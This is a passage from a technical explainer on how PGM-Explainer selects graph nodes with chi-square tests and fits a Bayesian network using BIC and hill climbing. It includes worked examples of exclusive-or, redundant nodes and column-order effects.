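- **Another parent of a child of t.** Call the child c. The arrow from t to c puts c in S(t). The arrow from the other parent to c puts that parent in S(c). Since c is in S(t), everything in S(c) is in U(t).

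Two rounds of tests are enough because every member of t's blanket is within two arrows of t. In the car example, S(battery) contains the battery, failure, headlights and lateness, and S(failure) adds the tank.

The proof relies on the perfect map in one step, which goes from an arrow between two variables to a pairwise dependence between them. That step fails for the hallway lamp and its switches.

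By Theorem 2, if t has no children in the perfect map, then S(t) alone contains the blanket. The blanket then consists only of t's parents, because the other nodes it could include are t's children and those children's other parents. Each parent has an arrow to t, so it is pairwise dependent on t and belongs to S(t).

In graph classification, the target meets this condition by design. The prediction can't influence the random perturbation indicators, so a network that draws every arrow towards the prediction describes the data correctly. In node classification, the condition may fail. The target's variable records whether the explainer altered the target's own features, and altering them can change the predictions for neighbouring nodes, so those nodes are naturally modelled as the target's children.

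Users can still impose the no-child constraint in such cases. Vu and Thai write that the parents of t in the resulting network will then be its true blanket, even if t has children in the perfect map, but their selection step doesn't guarantee this. With the constraint, the explainer keeps only S(t). When t is the battery, S(t) lacks the tank, and no later step can restore a variable that the selection dropped.

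The problem arises only when the other parent is pairwise independent of the target. In Vu and Thai's five-node network for node C, C and E are both parents of A. They also both descend from B, so they are pairwise dependent and S(C) includes E.

### Counting the tests

Under Theorem 2 the explainer tests each variable once against the target, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the size of the neighbourhood. Theorem 1 may require a test for every pair of variables, so the number grows with the square of the size:

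| Variables, including the target | Theorem 2 | Theorem 1, all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (the running example) | 4 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 499,500 |

The figures for Theorem 1 are upper limits, because the explainer needs S(v) only for variables related to the target. If ten of the 99 other variables are related to the target, 1,034 tests are enough.

For a single target with a large neighbourhood, Grow-Shrink therefore needs fewer tests than Theorem 1. The advantage of the pairwise tests is that each one uses the whole table, so a test on 800 samples uses all 800, however many variables the blanket contains.

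Pairwise results can also be reused, because whether two variables are related doesn't depend on which prediction the user wants to explain. One set of 4,950 tests gives U(t) for each of 100 nodes. Vu and Thai present this as a way to explain many node predictions in one batch.

### What the shortcut costs

U(t) can contain many variables outside the blanket, because a pairwise test also detects indirect relations. Suppose ten yes-or-no variables form a chain, v₁ → v₂ → … → v₁₀, in which v₁ is a fair coin toss and each later variable matches the one before it 75% of the time. If the target is v₁₀, its blanket is only v₉, because the earlier variables give no further information about v₁₀ once v₉ is known. But every pair of variables in the chain is dependent, so with perfect tests S(v₁₀) contains the whole chain and the selection removes nothing.

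Real tests miss the weakest of these relations. With 1,000 samples and counts equal to their averages, the statistics for the variables nearest the target are:

| Variable | Steps from the target | χ² | Kept at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₉ | 1 | 250 | yes |
| v₈ | 2 | 62.5 | yes |
| v₇ | 3 | 15.6 | yes |
| v₆ | 4 | 3.9 | yes, barely |
| v₅ | 5 | 1.0 | no |

The explainer would keep four variables where one is enough. More samples make this worse, because with 4,000 it would also keep v₅. The general version, which also collects every variable related to those four, would reach as far as v₂ with 1,000 samples and keep eight of the nine other variables.

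Here a conditional test would need little extra data, because fixing v₉ splits the samples into only two strata. Fixing v₉ also makes all the earlier variables independent of the target. The data problem therefore doesn't seem to require avoiding every conditional test. *Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* describes a method that uses conditional tests and has guarantees similar to Vu and Thai's two theorems. If the data have a perfect map and the tests make no errors, the method's basic version returns a set containing all parents and children of the target, and one further run returns the exact blanket.

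The shortcut does much less harm in graph classification. The explainer draws the perturbation indicators independently, so no node can be related to the prediction merely because it is related to another node. If a perfect map exists and the tests make no errors, S(t) consists of exactly the prediction and its blanket. In the running example, it contains A, B and C, all of which the model uses.

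Node classification is closer to the chain, since two nodes' variables can be related just because altering a third node changes both predictions. In Vu and Thai's five-node example, S(C) contains the three members of the blanket, but it also contains D, because C and D both depend on B.

Wan and colleagues offer some support for accepting extra variables. They took true blankets, removed members or added outsiders, and measured how accurately six methods predicted from the resulting sets. In every case they report, leaving out a member of the blanket reduced accuracy more than adding an irrelevant variable did. For a simple linear model, they show that an extra variable adds error because its coefficient has to be estimated. That error shrinks as the sample grows, while the error from a missing variable remains however much data there is.

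Those experiments measured prediction error, but an explanation also has to be readable. Someone who sees D in the network for C may think D is one of the reasons for the prediction. Extra variables also enlarge the search for a network. To limit the size, Vu and Thai rank the members of U(t) by how strongly they depend on t and keep only the top M. Theorem 1 no longer applies after this cut, because a member of the blanket can rank below variables outside it. The tank, for example, ranks last because its pairwise dependence on the battery is zero.

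## When do the tests select the wrong nodes?

The tests can miss a node that affects the target prediction or keep one that doesn't. Drawing more samples fixes some of these errors, but not those that arise because the explainer tests nodes one at a time or because a node's variable records more than whether the explainer altered that node.

### Nodes that cancel each other out

Suppose a model classes two accounts, A and B, as coordinated when their warning flags match. Both flags are 1, so the model originally predicts "coordinated". As in the running example, the explainer alters an account by setting its flag to 0. The prediction changes when the explainer alters exactly one account, but not when it alters both, because the flags then match again. This relation between the alterations and the change in prediction is called exclusive-or.

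With p = 1/2 and 200 samples, the average numbers of changes are:

| | B altered | B intact | Both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A altered | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| A intact | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

The prediction changes in half of the samples that alter A and in half of those that don't. The pairwise chi-square statistics for A and B are both 0. Unless one of them passes the test by chance, the explainer drops both, even though they are the only accounts the model uses. A test that holds B fixed would detect A with a statistic of 200, the maximum for 200 samples.

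This case has the same structure as the hallway lamp, so no perfect map exists and Vu and Thai's theorems do not apply. Some randomness in the outcome would not help. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) analyses a version in which a biased coin sometimes reverses the result, and each input alone still gives no information about it.

The cancellation does depend on p. In general, the prediction changes with probability 1 − p when the explainer alters A and with probability p when it doesn't. For n samples with average counts, the statistic is:

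χ² = n(1 − 2p)² / (2(1 − 2p + 2p²))

At p = 0.3 the two rates are 70% and 30%. With 100 samples the statistic is 13.8, far above the 3.84 needed at the 0.05 level, so the explainer would usually keep both accounts.

PyTorch Geometric fixes p at 1/2 and has no setting to change it. Its default replacement, a random 0 or 1, happens to expose the relation in this example because it breaks the exact balance. An altered flag keeps its value half the time, so the flags differ in 50% of the samples that alter A and in 25% of the others. If the table records every change of class, the statistic for 100 samples is 6.7.

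Changing p doesn't always help. Suppose a model copies C's flag if A's flag is 1 and B's flag if A's flag is 0, and all three flags start at 1. If the explainer leaves A intact, the prediction changes when C is altered. If the explainer alters A, the prediction changes when B is altered. The prediction changes with probability p in either case, so A is pairwise independent of the prediction for every p. The explainer would find B and C but never A, the account that determines which of their flags the model copies.

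### Nodes that can replace one another

Suppose that all five accounts in a group have a flag of 1, and that a model classifies the group as fraudulent if at least one account does. One unaltered account is enough to keep the prediction the same, so the prediction changes only when the explainer alters all five.

At p = 1/2, the prediction changes in 1/16 of the samples that alter a given account, because the other four must be altered too, and in none of the other samples. With 100 samples and average counts, the prediction changes about three times and the statistic is 3.2, below the threshold of 3.84. If exactly half of the samples alter a given account, the test keeps that account only when the prediction changes at least four times, which happens in about 38% of runs. In about 4% of runs, the prediction never changes.

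A perfect map does exist here, with an arrow from each account to the prediction, so the theorems apply and enough samples would reveal all five accounts. For k interchangeable nodes at p = 1/2, the statistic is n/(2ᵏ − 1), which reaches the threshold of 3.84 at about 120 samples for five nodes and about 3,900 for ten. Conditional tests don't solve the problem. Holding the other four accounts fixed splits 100 samples into 16 strata, and only the stratum with all four altered, about six samples, contains any changes in the prediction. The statistic rises to 6.25, but with 16 nominal degrees of freedom it would have to exceed 26.3.

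The two examples respond differently to p. These are the statistics for 100 samples:

| p | Exclusive-or pair | Five interchangeable nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 13.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.9 | 39.0 | 16.0 |

Lowering p to find the exclusive-or pair makes the interchangeable nodes even harder to find. With a high p, the tests find both, but each sample then keeps little of the original input, and the model's behaviour on such inputs may do little to explain the prediction being studied.

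This kind of redundancy occurs in standard benchmarks. One common benchmark for graph explainers adds five-node "houses", each a square with a triangle on top, to a larger graph. It counts the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber et al., 2021) found that the triangle or the square alone led to the correct prediction about as reliably as the whole house.

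Suppose, as a simplification, that the prediction survives as long as the features of either the triangle or the square are all intact. The two shoulder nodes belong to both shapes. With 100 samples at p = 1/2, the pairwise tests give:

| Node | Changes when altered | Changes when intact | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shoulder | 100% | 69% | 18.5 |
| Top | 94% | 75% | 6.7 |
| Each bottom node | 88% | 81% | 0.7 |

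The explainer would typically return the triangle without indicating that the square would work equally well. The bottom nodes would need about 520 samples to reach the threshold.

Whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) cites a warning by Faber and colleagues against expecting an explainer to find a whole pattern when part of it is enough for the model. The triangle is a reasonable answer for a user who wants one sufficient reason for the prediction, but a poor one for a user who wants to know what changes would overturn it, because breaking the triangle at its top leaves the square intact.

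### Why many joint effects still show up

A node that changes the prediction only when another node is also altered can still have a pairwise effect, as account B does in the running example. This is always so in models where altering more nodes never restores the original prediction once it has changed. A node's pairwise effect is an average over all the ways of altering the other nodes. In these models, altering the node either changes the prediction or makes no difference in each case, so nothing offsets the cases in which it causes a change. Every node that matters therefore has a positive effect at any p between 0 and 1, although the effect may be small, as with the five interchangeable accounts. A node that matters can have zero effect only if altering it sometimes undoes a change that other alterations caused, and these cases exactly balance those in which it causes a change.

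Some evidence suggests that such balance is uncommon in practice. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked random sets of words and image patches and used a Fourier transform to split each model's output into contributions from single features, pairs and larger groups. In this transform, a single feature's contribution is half the difference between the average output with the feature intact and with it masked. A pairwise test at p = 1/2 checks for the same difference. An exclusive-or pair makes a large contribution as a pair, but its members make none individually.

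Butler and colleagues took the groups of features with the largest contributions and checked, for each group, what share of its subsets with one feature fewer also had among the largest contributions. The average was consistently above 80% for a sentiment classifier and an image-captioning task. This average somewhat overstates the result for interactions, because it includes single features, whose only smaller subset is the empty one. The models also process text and images rather than graphs. Still, the result suggests that pure exclusive-or is the exception.

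A more theoretical defence is that exact cancellations have zero probability of occurring if all of a network's probabilities are drawn at random. Marx and colleagues cite a proof that violations of faithfulness have measure zero among discrete networks. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, prove that an arbitrarily small adjustment can make an unfaithful network faithful, and that a faithful network stays faithful under any small enough adjustment.

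This defence is weak for perturbation data, because the user or the software sets p to exactly 1/2 rather than drawing it at random, and a deterministic model fills the prediction's table with zeros and ones. Near-cancellations are also a problem. At p = 0.45 the exclusive-or pair has a perfect map, but its statistic for 100 samples is 1.0, and the explainer would need almost 400 samples to reach the threshold. Marx and colleagues note that such violations are surprisingly common in finite samples.

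### Testing nodes in groups

Some methods look for joint effects directly. Marx and colleagues weaken the faithfulness assumption so that a relation may stay hidden until the test takes one more variable into account. They adapt the Grow-Shrink algorithm to this assumption and prove that it still finds the Markov blanket. The weaker assumption covers exclusive-or of two variables but not similar relations among more variables. For example, if the prediction changes only when the explainer alters an odd number of three nodes, any two of those nodes together give no information about the prediction.

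Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, extend the idea to k further variables. Ordinary faithfulness corresponds to k = 0, exclusive-or needs k = 1, and the odd-number rule for three nodes needs k = 2. Their algorithm, kOMB, is another version of Grow-Shrink that can add several variables at once. It relies on three assumptions:

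- Every independence that the graph implies holds in the data.
- If the graph leaves two variables connected when a set S is fixed, there are at most k other variables that reveal the dependence. With those fixed, the two variables stay dependent whichever members of S the test also fixes.
- If fixing some members of S makes two variables independent, then fixing at most l of them is enough. This keeps the conditional tests small.

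The guarantee also requires the tests to make no errors. For the algorithm to return the blanket without extra variables, the variables that reveal each member's dependence must also belong to the blanket.

In the worst case, the running time is proportional to nᵏ⁺¹Kᵏ⁺ˡ⁺¹N, where n is the number of variables, K is the size of the largest candidate blanket and N is the number of samples. With 100 variables and a largest candidate blanket of ten variables, increasing k by one multiplies this bound by 1,000.

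Lee and colleagues first tested kOMB on small networks in which three fair coins determine a fourth variable, with a 10% chance of error. They drew 100 samples at a time and measured the F1 score. This score combines the share of the blanket that a method finds with the share of its selections that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

| The fourth variable is usually 1 when | Grow-Shrink | kOMB, k = 1 | kOMB, k = 2 |
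|---|---|---|---|
| an odd number of coins show 1 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| exactly one coin shows 1 | 0.313 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| at least one coin shows 1 | 0.365 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| all three coins show 1 | 0.410 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Only the odd-number rule violates faithfulness. The gains on other rules show that testing groups can also help when a pairwise relation exists but is too weak to detect in a small sample. The last rule has the same form as the redundancy example, with three interchangeable nodes instead of five, and k = 2 does no better than k = 1 on it.

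The results on larger benchmark networks, with 5,000 samples, are harder to interpret. With k = l = 2, kOMB scored 0.82 on the Alarm1 network, against 0.77 for the best existing method. On Barley, whose variables have many possible values, it scored 0.52 with k = l = 1 but only 0.31 with k = l = 2. With k = l = 2 it also took 336 seconds, while most existing methods took one or two.

These comparisons change k and l together. The paper's full results include k = 1 with l = 2, which scored 0.82 on Alarm1 and 0.31 on Barley, the same as k = l = 2 to two decimals. The differences therefore seem to come almost entirely from l, and there is little evidence from the benchmarks that searching for relations among four variables helps. Without a score for k = 0, we also can't tell from them how much k = 1 contributes. Lee and colleagues present kOMB as a proof of concept and leave open how to choose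 k and l in advance.

An explainer for graph classification could use a simpler version of the idea by treating each pair of nodes as one variable with four states and testing it against the prediction. The exclusive-or pair would then score 200 in 200 samples. A graph with 100 nodes has a manageable 4,950 pairs, but about 250 unrelated pairs would pass a 0.05 threshold by chance.

Perturbation data also remove one difficulty that Marx and colleagues describe. When one variable is the exclusive-or of two fair coin flips, any two of the three variables determine the third, so one cannot tell from the data alone which is the common effect. In perturbation data it must be the prediction, because the explainer drew the other two variables at random.

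### Nodes related to the target without influencing it

Node classification leads to a different kind of wrong selection, because each node's variable combines two bits. For example, in a chain of three accounts, X rated Y, Y rated Z, and all three have a flag of 1. A two-layer model passes information from each account to the one it rated, and classifies an account as fraudulent if any account before it in the chain has a flag of 1.

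Nothing comes before X, so the prediction for X is always "not fraudulent". The prediction for Y changes whenever the explainer alters X. The prediction for Z changes only when the explainer alters both X and Y. Z's own flag affects no prediction.

Suppose the target is the prediction for Y. With 100 samples at p = 1/2, the test between Z's variable and Y's gives a statistic of 100, far above the 16.9 needed with nine degrees of freedom. The test between X's variable and Y's also gives 100. The explainer therefore keeps both X and Z, although X is the only account that influences the target.

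Testing the bits separately shows where Z's score comes from:

| | Y altered | Prediction for Y changed |
|---|---|---|
| Z altered | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction for Z changed | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The 33.3 in the first column arises because Y's flag affects the prediction for Z. The 33.3 in the second arises because X affects the predictions for both Y and Z. Only the top right cell measures whether Z's flag affects the target prediction, and it is 0.

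The chi-square test is correct here, because Z's variable does depend on Y's. Z's variable also belongs to the Markov blanket, because it gives information that X's variable doesn't contain about whether the explainer altered Y. Grow-Shrink would therefore keep Z too. The mistake would be to conclude that Z influences the target prediction because its variable depends on the target's. A conditional test would help in a slightly different model, in which the prediction for Z depended on X alone. Z and Y would then be related only through X, and holding X fixed would remove the relation.

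The no-child constraint makes the misreading more likely. An unconstrained network can show Z as a child of Y, but under the constraint Vu and Thai's procedure would draw an arrow from Z to Y, wrongly suggesting that Z influences Y. PyTorch Geometric also gives the target node a p-value of 0 without testing it, so the explanation always includes that node, even in the chain, where Y's own flag has no effect on the prediction for Y.

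The tests may often select nodes for the wrong reason. If edges carry information in both directions, every node close enough to influence the target's prediction is also close enough for the target's features to influence that node's prediction. Every candidate could then pass the test because the target's features influence its prediction, even if it has no effect on the target's prediction.

A simple remedy would be to test each node's perturbation indicator against the change in the target prediction alone, as the method already does for graph classification. In the chain, X would score 100 and Z would score 0. Each test would have one degree of freedom instead of up to nine, so real influences would be easier to detect. Explaining all the predictions in a 100-node graph would take 10,000 tests instead of 4,950, but no further runs of the model. The explanation would no longer show how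 the predictions for neighbouring nodes vary together, which is part of what Vu and Thai wanted the combined variable to capture.

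## How is the network fitted to the selected nodes?

After selection, the explainer has a short list of variables and their columns in the perturbation table. Fitting the network means choosing the arrows between these variables, then filling in the conditional probability tables. Filling in the tables only takes counting. For example, the probability that the prediction changes when A is altered is the share of samples with A altered in which the prediction changed. Choosing the arrows is harder. Vu and Thai score each candidate network and search for the one with the best score. PyTorch Geometric skips this step and fits no network.

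### The BIC score

A network assigns a probability to every row of the table. Its log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and it rises toward zero as the network makes the observed rows more probable. Adding an arrow never lowers the log-likelihood, because a larger conditional probability table can reproduce a smaller one. A search for the highest log-likelihood would therefore tend to connect every pair of variables.

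The BIC score (Bayesian information criterion) subtracts a penalty for size. Kitson and Constantinou (2025), in *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

BIC = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Nᵢⱼₖ log(Nᵢⱼₖ / Nᵢⱼ) − (log n / 2) × F

The first part is the log-likelihood. The index i runs over the variables, j over the combinations of values that variable i's parents can take, and k over the values of variable i itself. Nᵢⱼ is the number of samples in which the parents have combination j, and Nᵢⱼₖ is the number of those samples in which variable i also has value k. Nᵢⱼₖ/Nᵢⱼ is the probability of value k given combination j in the fitted table. Terms with Nᵢⱼₖ = 0 contribute nothing.

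In the second part, n is the number of samples and F is the number of free parameters. A yes-or-no variable has one free parameter for each combination of its parents' values, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes".

In the running example with 200 samples and average counts, the prediction changes 75 times. If t has no parents, its column has a log-likelihood of 75 ln(75/200) + 125 ln(125/200) = −132.3. Subtracting a penalty of ln(200)/2 = 2.65 for its one free parameter gives t a contribution of −135.0 to the score. A network's score is the sum of one such contribution per variable, so adding an arrow into t changes only t's contribution.

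Vu and Thai chose BIC because it is consistent. If the data have a perfect map, then as the number of samples grows, the probability that the perfect map has the highest score and every network with different independences scores strictly lower approaches 1. Chickering and Meek (2002), in *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks*, credit the proof of consistency to Haughton.

This is because the two parts of the score grow at different rates. Leaving out a necessary arrow lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to n, while the penalty for including it grows only with log n. An unnecessary arrow raises the log-likelihood by fitting noise, but only by about half a point per extra parameter on average, however large the sample. The penalty per parameter is 2.65 at 200 samples and 3.80 at 2,000, so it eventually outweighs the gain from fitting noise.

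### Adding one arrow at a time

The number of possible networks grows very quickly with the number of variables. Five variables allow 29,281 directed graphs without cycles, which a computer can check one by one, but ten allow more than 4 × 10¹⁸. Vu and Thai mention exhaustive search as an option but prefer hill climbing, which they found runs much faster and returns good solutions.

Hill climbing usually starts from a network without arrows. At each step, it scores every network without cycles that can be made by adding, removing or reversing one arrow in the current network, and moves to the one that raises the score most. It stops when no single change raises the score.

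In the running example, suppose for now that every arrow must point towards t. The search adds A first, then B, then C. B and C are interchangeable here, so their order is arbitrary. The last row shows what would happen if D had passed the tests and the search considered it too:

| Parents of t | Log-likelihood of t's column | Free parameters | Penalty | t's share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
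| none | −132.3 | 1 | 2.6 | −135.0 |
| A | −56.2 | 2 | 5.3 | −61.5 |
| A, B | −34.7 | 4 | 10.6 | −45.3 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 8 | 21.2 | −21.2 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 16 | 42.4 | −42.4 |

Adding A as a parent raises the log-likelihood by 76.1 and the penalty by 2.6. Adding B then raises them by 21.6 and 5.3, and adding C raises them by 34.7 and 10.6. The model treats B and C alike, but C raises the log-likelihood more because it is added last and removes all the remaining uncertainty. With A, B and C as parents, the network predicts every sample perfectly, so the search stops there, since adding D would raise the penalty by another 21.2 without improving the fit.

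The penalty doubles with each new parent because the table doubles in size. At 200 samples, a tenth parent would add 512 parameters and raise the penalty by 1,356 points. The log-likelihood of t's column can rise by at most 132.3 in total, so BIC keeps the table small even without a cap on the number of variables.

### Reading the fitted table

The fitted network has arrows from A, B and C to t and none between the accounts. Each account's own table gives a 50% chance of alteration. The table for t has eight rows, each based on 25 samples:

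| A altered | B altered | C altered | Probability that the prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0% |
| no | no | yes | 0% |
| no | yes | no | 0% |
| no | yes | yes | 0% |
| yes | no | no | 0% |
| yes | no | yes | 100% |
| yes | yes | no | 100% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

This is the model's rule, with one row for each case. A user can also query the network about situations that leave some accounts unspecified. If we know only that the explainer altered B, four equally likely rows fit, and the prediction changes in two of them, so the probability of a change is 50%. If we also know that A was intact, the probability falls to 0%.

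The network can also answer queries in the other direction, such as how likely it is that the explainer altered B, given that the prediction changed. Three equally likely rows lead to a change, and B is altered in two of them, so the probability is 67%. If we also learn that C was intact, only one row remains and the probability rises to 100%. If we instead learn that C was altered, the probability falls to 50%, because altering C already accounts for the change. The battery and the empty tank are related in the same way once the car has failed to start.

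In real tables, each row's probability is only an estimate from the samples that fall in that row. In node classification, every variable has four states, so three parents give 64 rows. With 800 samples, each row gets an average of 12.5.

### Where the search gets stuck

Hill climbing can stop at a network that no single change improves, even though a much better one exists. The exclusive-or pair is an extreme case. Suppose both accounts somehow pass the selection tests, and the table has 200 samples with average counts. Two arrows into the prediction would raise the log-likelihood by 138.6 for a penalty of 7.9. But either arrow alone adds a penalty of 2.6 without raising the log-likelihood, so hill climbing adds neither and returns a network without arrows.

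This failure comes from the search, because BIC scores the right network far above the empty one. Chickering and Meek show that their greedy search does not need a perfect map if the data satisfy a weaker condition, composition, which means that a variable that depends on a set of others also depends on at least one member of that set. With unlimited data, their search then finds a network that can represent the distribution and cannot be simplified without losing that ability. Exclusive-or violates composition because the prediction depends on the pair but on neither account alone.

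The running example has a second problem when the search may draw arrows in any direction. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, explain that BIC gives the same score to all networks that imply the same independences. The arrows A → t and t → A both show only that A and t are related, and each adds 76.1 to the log-likelihood and incurs a penalty of 2.6. The first arrow that hill climbing adds therefore always has an arbitrary direction. Programs often break such ties by the order of the table's columns.

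Suppose the prediction's column comes first and a tie goes to the arrow that leaves the earlier column. Hill climbing then builds this network:

| Step | Arrow added | Increase in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t → A | 73.4 |
| 2 | B → A | 9.5 |
| 3 | t → B | 4.1 |
| 4 | C → B | 9.5 |
| 5 | t → C | 4.1 |
| 6 | C → A | 2.5 |

The arrow B → A appears in the second step even though a random number generator drew the bits for A and B independently. The reversed arrow at t makes t a parent of A, so the search compares A and B among samples with the same outcome, where the two are related. Among samples where the outcome did not change, A is never altered when B is altered, but it is altered in a third of the samples where B is intact.

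After six steps, every pair among t, A, B and C has an arrow, and no single change raises the score. The score has risen by 103.2 in total, compared with 113.8 for the network with three arrows into t. Both networks fit the data perfectly and yield the same result for every query, but the six-arrow network needs 15 parameters for these four variables instead of 11. It also makes the prediction a parent of every account that affects it.

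Kitson and Constantinou's 2025 paper shows the same mechanism on a standard test network for diagnosing lung disease. In that network, lung cancer and tuberculosis both point to a variable that records whether the patient has either. With 10,000 rows and the columns in alphabetical order, hill climbing drew the arrow between lung cancer and this variable the wrong way round. It then reversed the arrow for tuberculosis too, and added a false arrow from lung cancer to tuberculosis.

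Column order can have a large effect. Kitson and Constantinou (2022) ran hill climbing on data from 16 known networks of 8 to 109 variables, with between 1,000 and a million samples. They measured the F1 score of the recovered arrows, and counted a wrong direction as an error only if the independences determine the direction. Replacing the worst column order with the best raised the score by 0.41 on average. Replacing alphabetical order with the best raised it by 0.215, more than the 0.16 gained from a hundred times as much data.

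In *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, Chickering (2002) proves that a better method, a two-phase greedy search, finds the perfect map, if there is one, when the data are unlimited. This search treats all networks with the same independences as a single candidate. It adds arrows until the score stops rising, then removes arrows until the score stops rising again. In the running example, it could replace the six-arrow network with an equivalent one in which t comes last, then delete the three arrows among A, B and C for a gain of 10.6 points. Ordinary hill climbing cannot do this because reversing the arrows does not itself raise the score.

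Tabu search, a simpler remedy, accepts some changes that don't improve the score and keeps a list of recent networks to avoid returning to them. In the 2022 comparison, its F1 score still differed by 0.28 on average between the best and worst column orders.

### Keeping the target at the end

Vu and Thai's no-child constraint prevents the second trap by allowing no arrows out of the target. Their algorithm works as follows:

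1. It finds the best-scoring network for the selected variables without t.
2. It puts t back and treats every selected variable as a possible parent.
3. It tests each possible parent for independence from t with all the other possible parents held fixed, and drops one that passes as independent. It repeats this until every remaining variable depends on t given the rest.
4. It draws an arrow from each remaining variable to t.

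The third step is the same as the shrinking phase of Grow-Shrink, and it contains the method's only conditional independence tests. In the running example, the test of B holds A and C fixed. The only informative samples are the 50 with A altered and C intact, where the prediction depends on whether B is altered. The statistic is 50 with four nominal degrees of freedom, far above the threshold of 9.5, so B stays. The statistic is also 50 for C, and it is 150 for A. If D had passed the pairwise test by chance, the conditional test would remove it, because A, B and C together determine the prediction.

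Conditional tests can also run short of data, which is why Vu and Thai avoided them during selection. Suppose the graph contains 80 more accounts that the model ignores. At a significance level of 0.05, about four of them will pass the pairwise tests by chance. Testing B now requires fixing six variables, which gives 64 strata. B's statistic still cannot exceed about 50, but the threshold for 64 nominal degrees of freedom is 83.7. If the program tests B before removing the irrelevant accounts, it drops B.

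That calculation assumes a test that sums over the strata. Vu and Thai's other rule, which treats variables as dependent if any one stratum shows dependence, would probably keep B, but it makes false alarms more likely elsewhere. The shortage of samples is far worse in node classification. With ten possible parents of four states each, the test would need a stratum for each combination of nine variables, or 262,144 strata for about a thousand samples.

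BIC would work better with the 80 extra accounts. Hill climbing would again add A, B and C first, and after that no irrelevant account could improve the fit. An explainer could therefore keep the constraint but choose the parents of t by BIC score instead of by elimination.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Vu and Thai's Theorem 3 covers the constrained network, assuming the data have a perfect map in which t has no children. If we take the best-scoring network for the other variables and add an arrow to t from each of its true parents, then with unlimited data the result implies exactly the same independences as the perfect map.

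The proof relies on the score being a sum with one term per variable. Since t has no children, removing it from the perfect map leaves the parents of every other variable unchanged. The completed network and the perfect map also give t the same parents, so t contributes the same amount to both scores. Any difference between the scores must then come from the other variables.

If the completed network implied a false independence, its log-likelihood would fall short of the perfect map's by an amount proportional to n, which the penalty could not make up for. If it implied no false independence but missed a true one, it would fit as well as the perfect map but need more parameters. In both cases, the perfect map without t would have scored higher on the other variables than the network assumed to score best, which is a contradiction.

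The theorem assumes that the search finds the best-scoring network and that the true parents of t have been identified. Hill climbing may not find that network, and the conditional tests may get the parents wrong, so the theorem is better read as a result about the algorithm's design than as a guarantee for a network fitted to 800 samples.

If t does have children in the perfect map, the constraint changes the network. Vu and Thai illustrate this with node C in their five-node pattern. Their two fitted networks give each variable these parents:

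| Variable | Parents without the constraint | Parents with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A | C, E | B, E |
| B | none | none |
| C | B | A, B, E |
| D | B | B |
| E | D | D |

The arrow C → A now points from A to C, and there are two new arrows, B → A and E → C. B → A is needed because B influences A through C in the original network, and the algorithm fits the other variables without C. E → C is needed because C and E are both parents of A there, so they are related once A is known.

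The constrained network is easier to read. The parents of C are now its Markov blanket, A, B and E, so the user doesn't need to know that a Markov blanket also includes the other parents of a node's children. If A, B and E are known, the user can look up the probabilities for C in one row of one table. In the original network, the user would have to multiply P(C | B) by P(A | C, E) for each state of C and rescale the results to add up to 1.

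In exchange, the constrained network has more parameters and no longer shows some independences. The original implies that C and D are independent once B is known, but the constrained one does not. Each variable has four states, so the original has 87 free parameters and the constrained one has 267, of which 192 belong to the table for C. At 800 samples, the extra 180 parameters would lower the BIC score by about 600 points. Vu and Thai acknowledge that the original network is faithful to the data, but worry that it might mislead non-experts.

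### What the arrows mean

In graph classification, the explainer sets each node's bit at random, so an arrow from a node to t means that altering the node affects the model's output. Kitson and Constantinou (2022) note that data from interventions can determine arrow directions that observational data cannot. The no-child constraint builds the known direction, from node to t, into the network.

Arrows between two input nodes have no such meaning in graph classification. The perturbation bits are independent by design, so the correct network is a star with every arrow pointing at t. An arrow between inputs comes either from a reversed arrow at t, as in the six-step example, or from sampling noise.

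Noise produces false arrows often enough to matter. An arrow between two bits adds one parameter, so at 200 samples it enters the network when it raises the log-likelihood by more than 2.65. This happens for about 2% of pairs of independent bits. Ten selected nodes form 45 pairs, so we would expect about one false arrow per explanation. At 1,000 samples the rate falls to 0.9% per pair, or one false arrow in every two or three explanations. The no-child constraint doesn't remove these arrows, because its first step fits a network to the inputs alone, but an explainer could forbid them.

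In node classification, arrows between nodes can reflect real relations, but their direction may be arbitrary. In the chain of accounts where X rated Y and Y rated Z, the prediction for Y changes exactly when the explainer alters X, so X and Z are independent once Y's variable is known. The networks X → Y → Z, X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z all imply this and all have 19 free parameters, so their BIC scores are equal however much data is used. BIC therefore can't rule out the last network, even though it shows influence running backwards along the chain.

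The probabilities in a fitted network are usually more reliable than its arrows. Margaritis and Thrun compared hill climbing with their full Grow-Shrink method for learning networks on data from an artificial 25-variable network. Hill climbing came slightly closer to the true probabilities but made many more errors in the arrows and their directions. The log-likelihood also varied much less than the arrows in the 2022 study of column order. Whether the same is true of PGM-Explainer is unknown because the experiments never checked the learned dependencies, as a referee of Vu and Thai's paper objected.

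## Which settings decide what the explanation shows?

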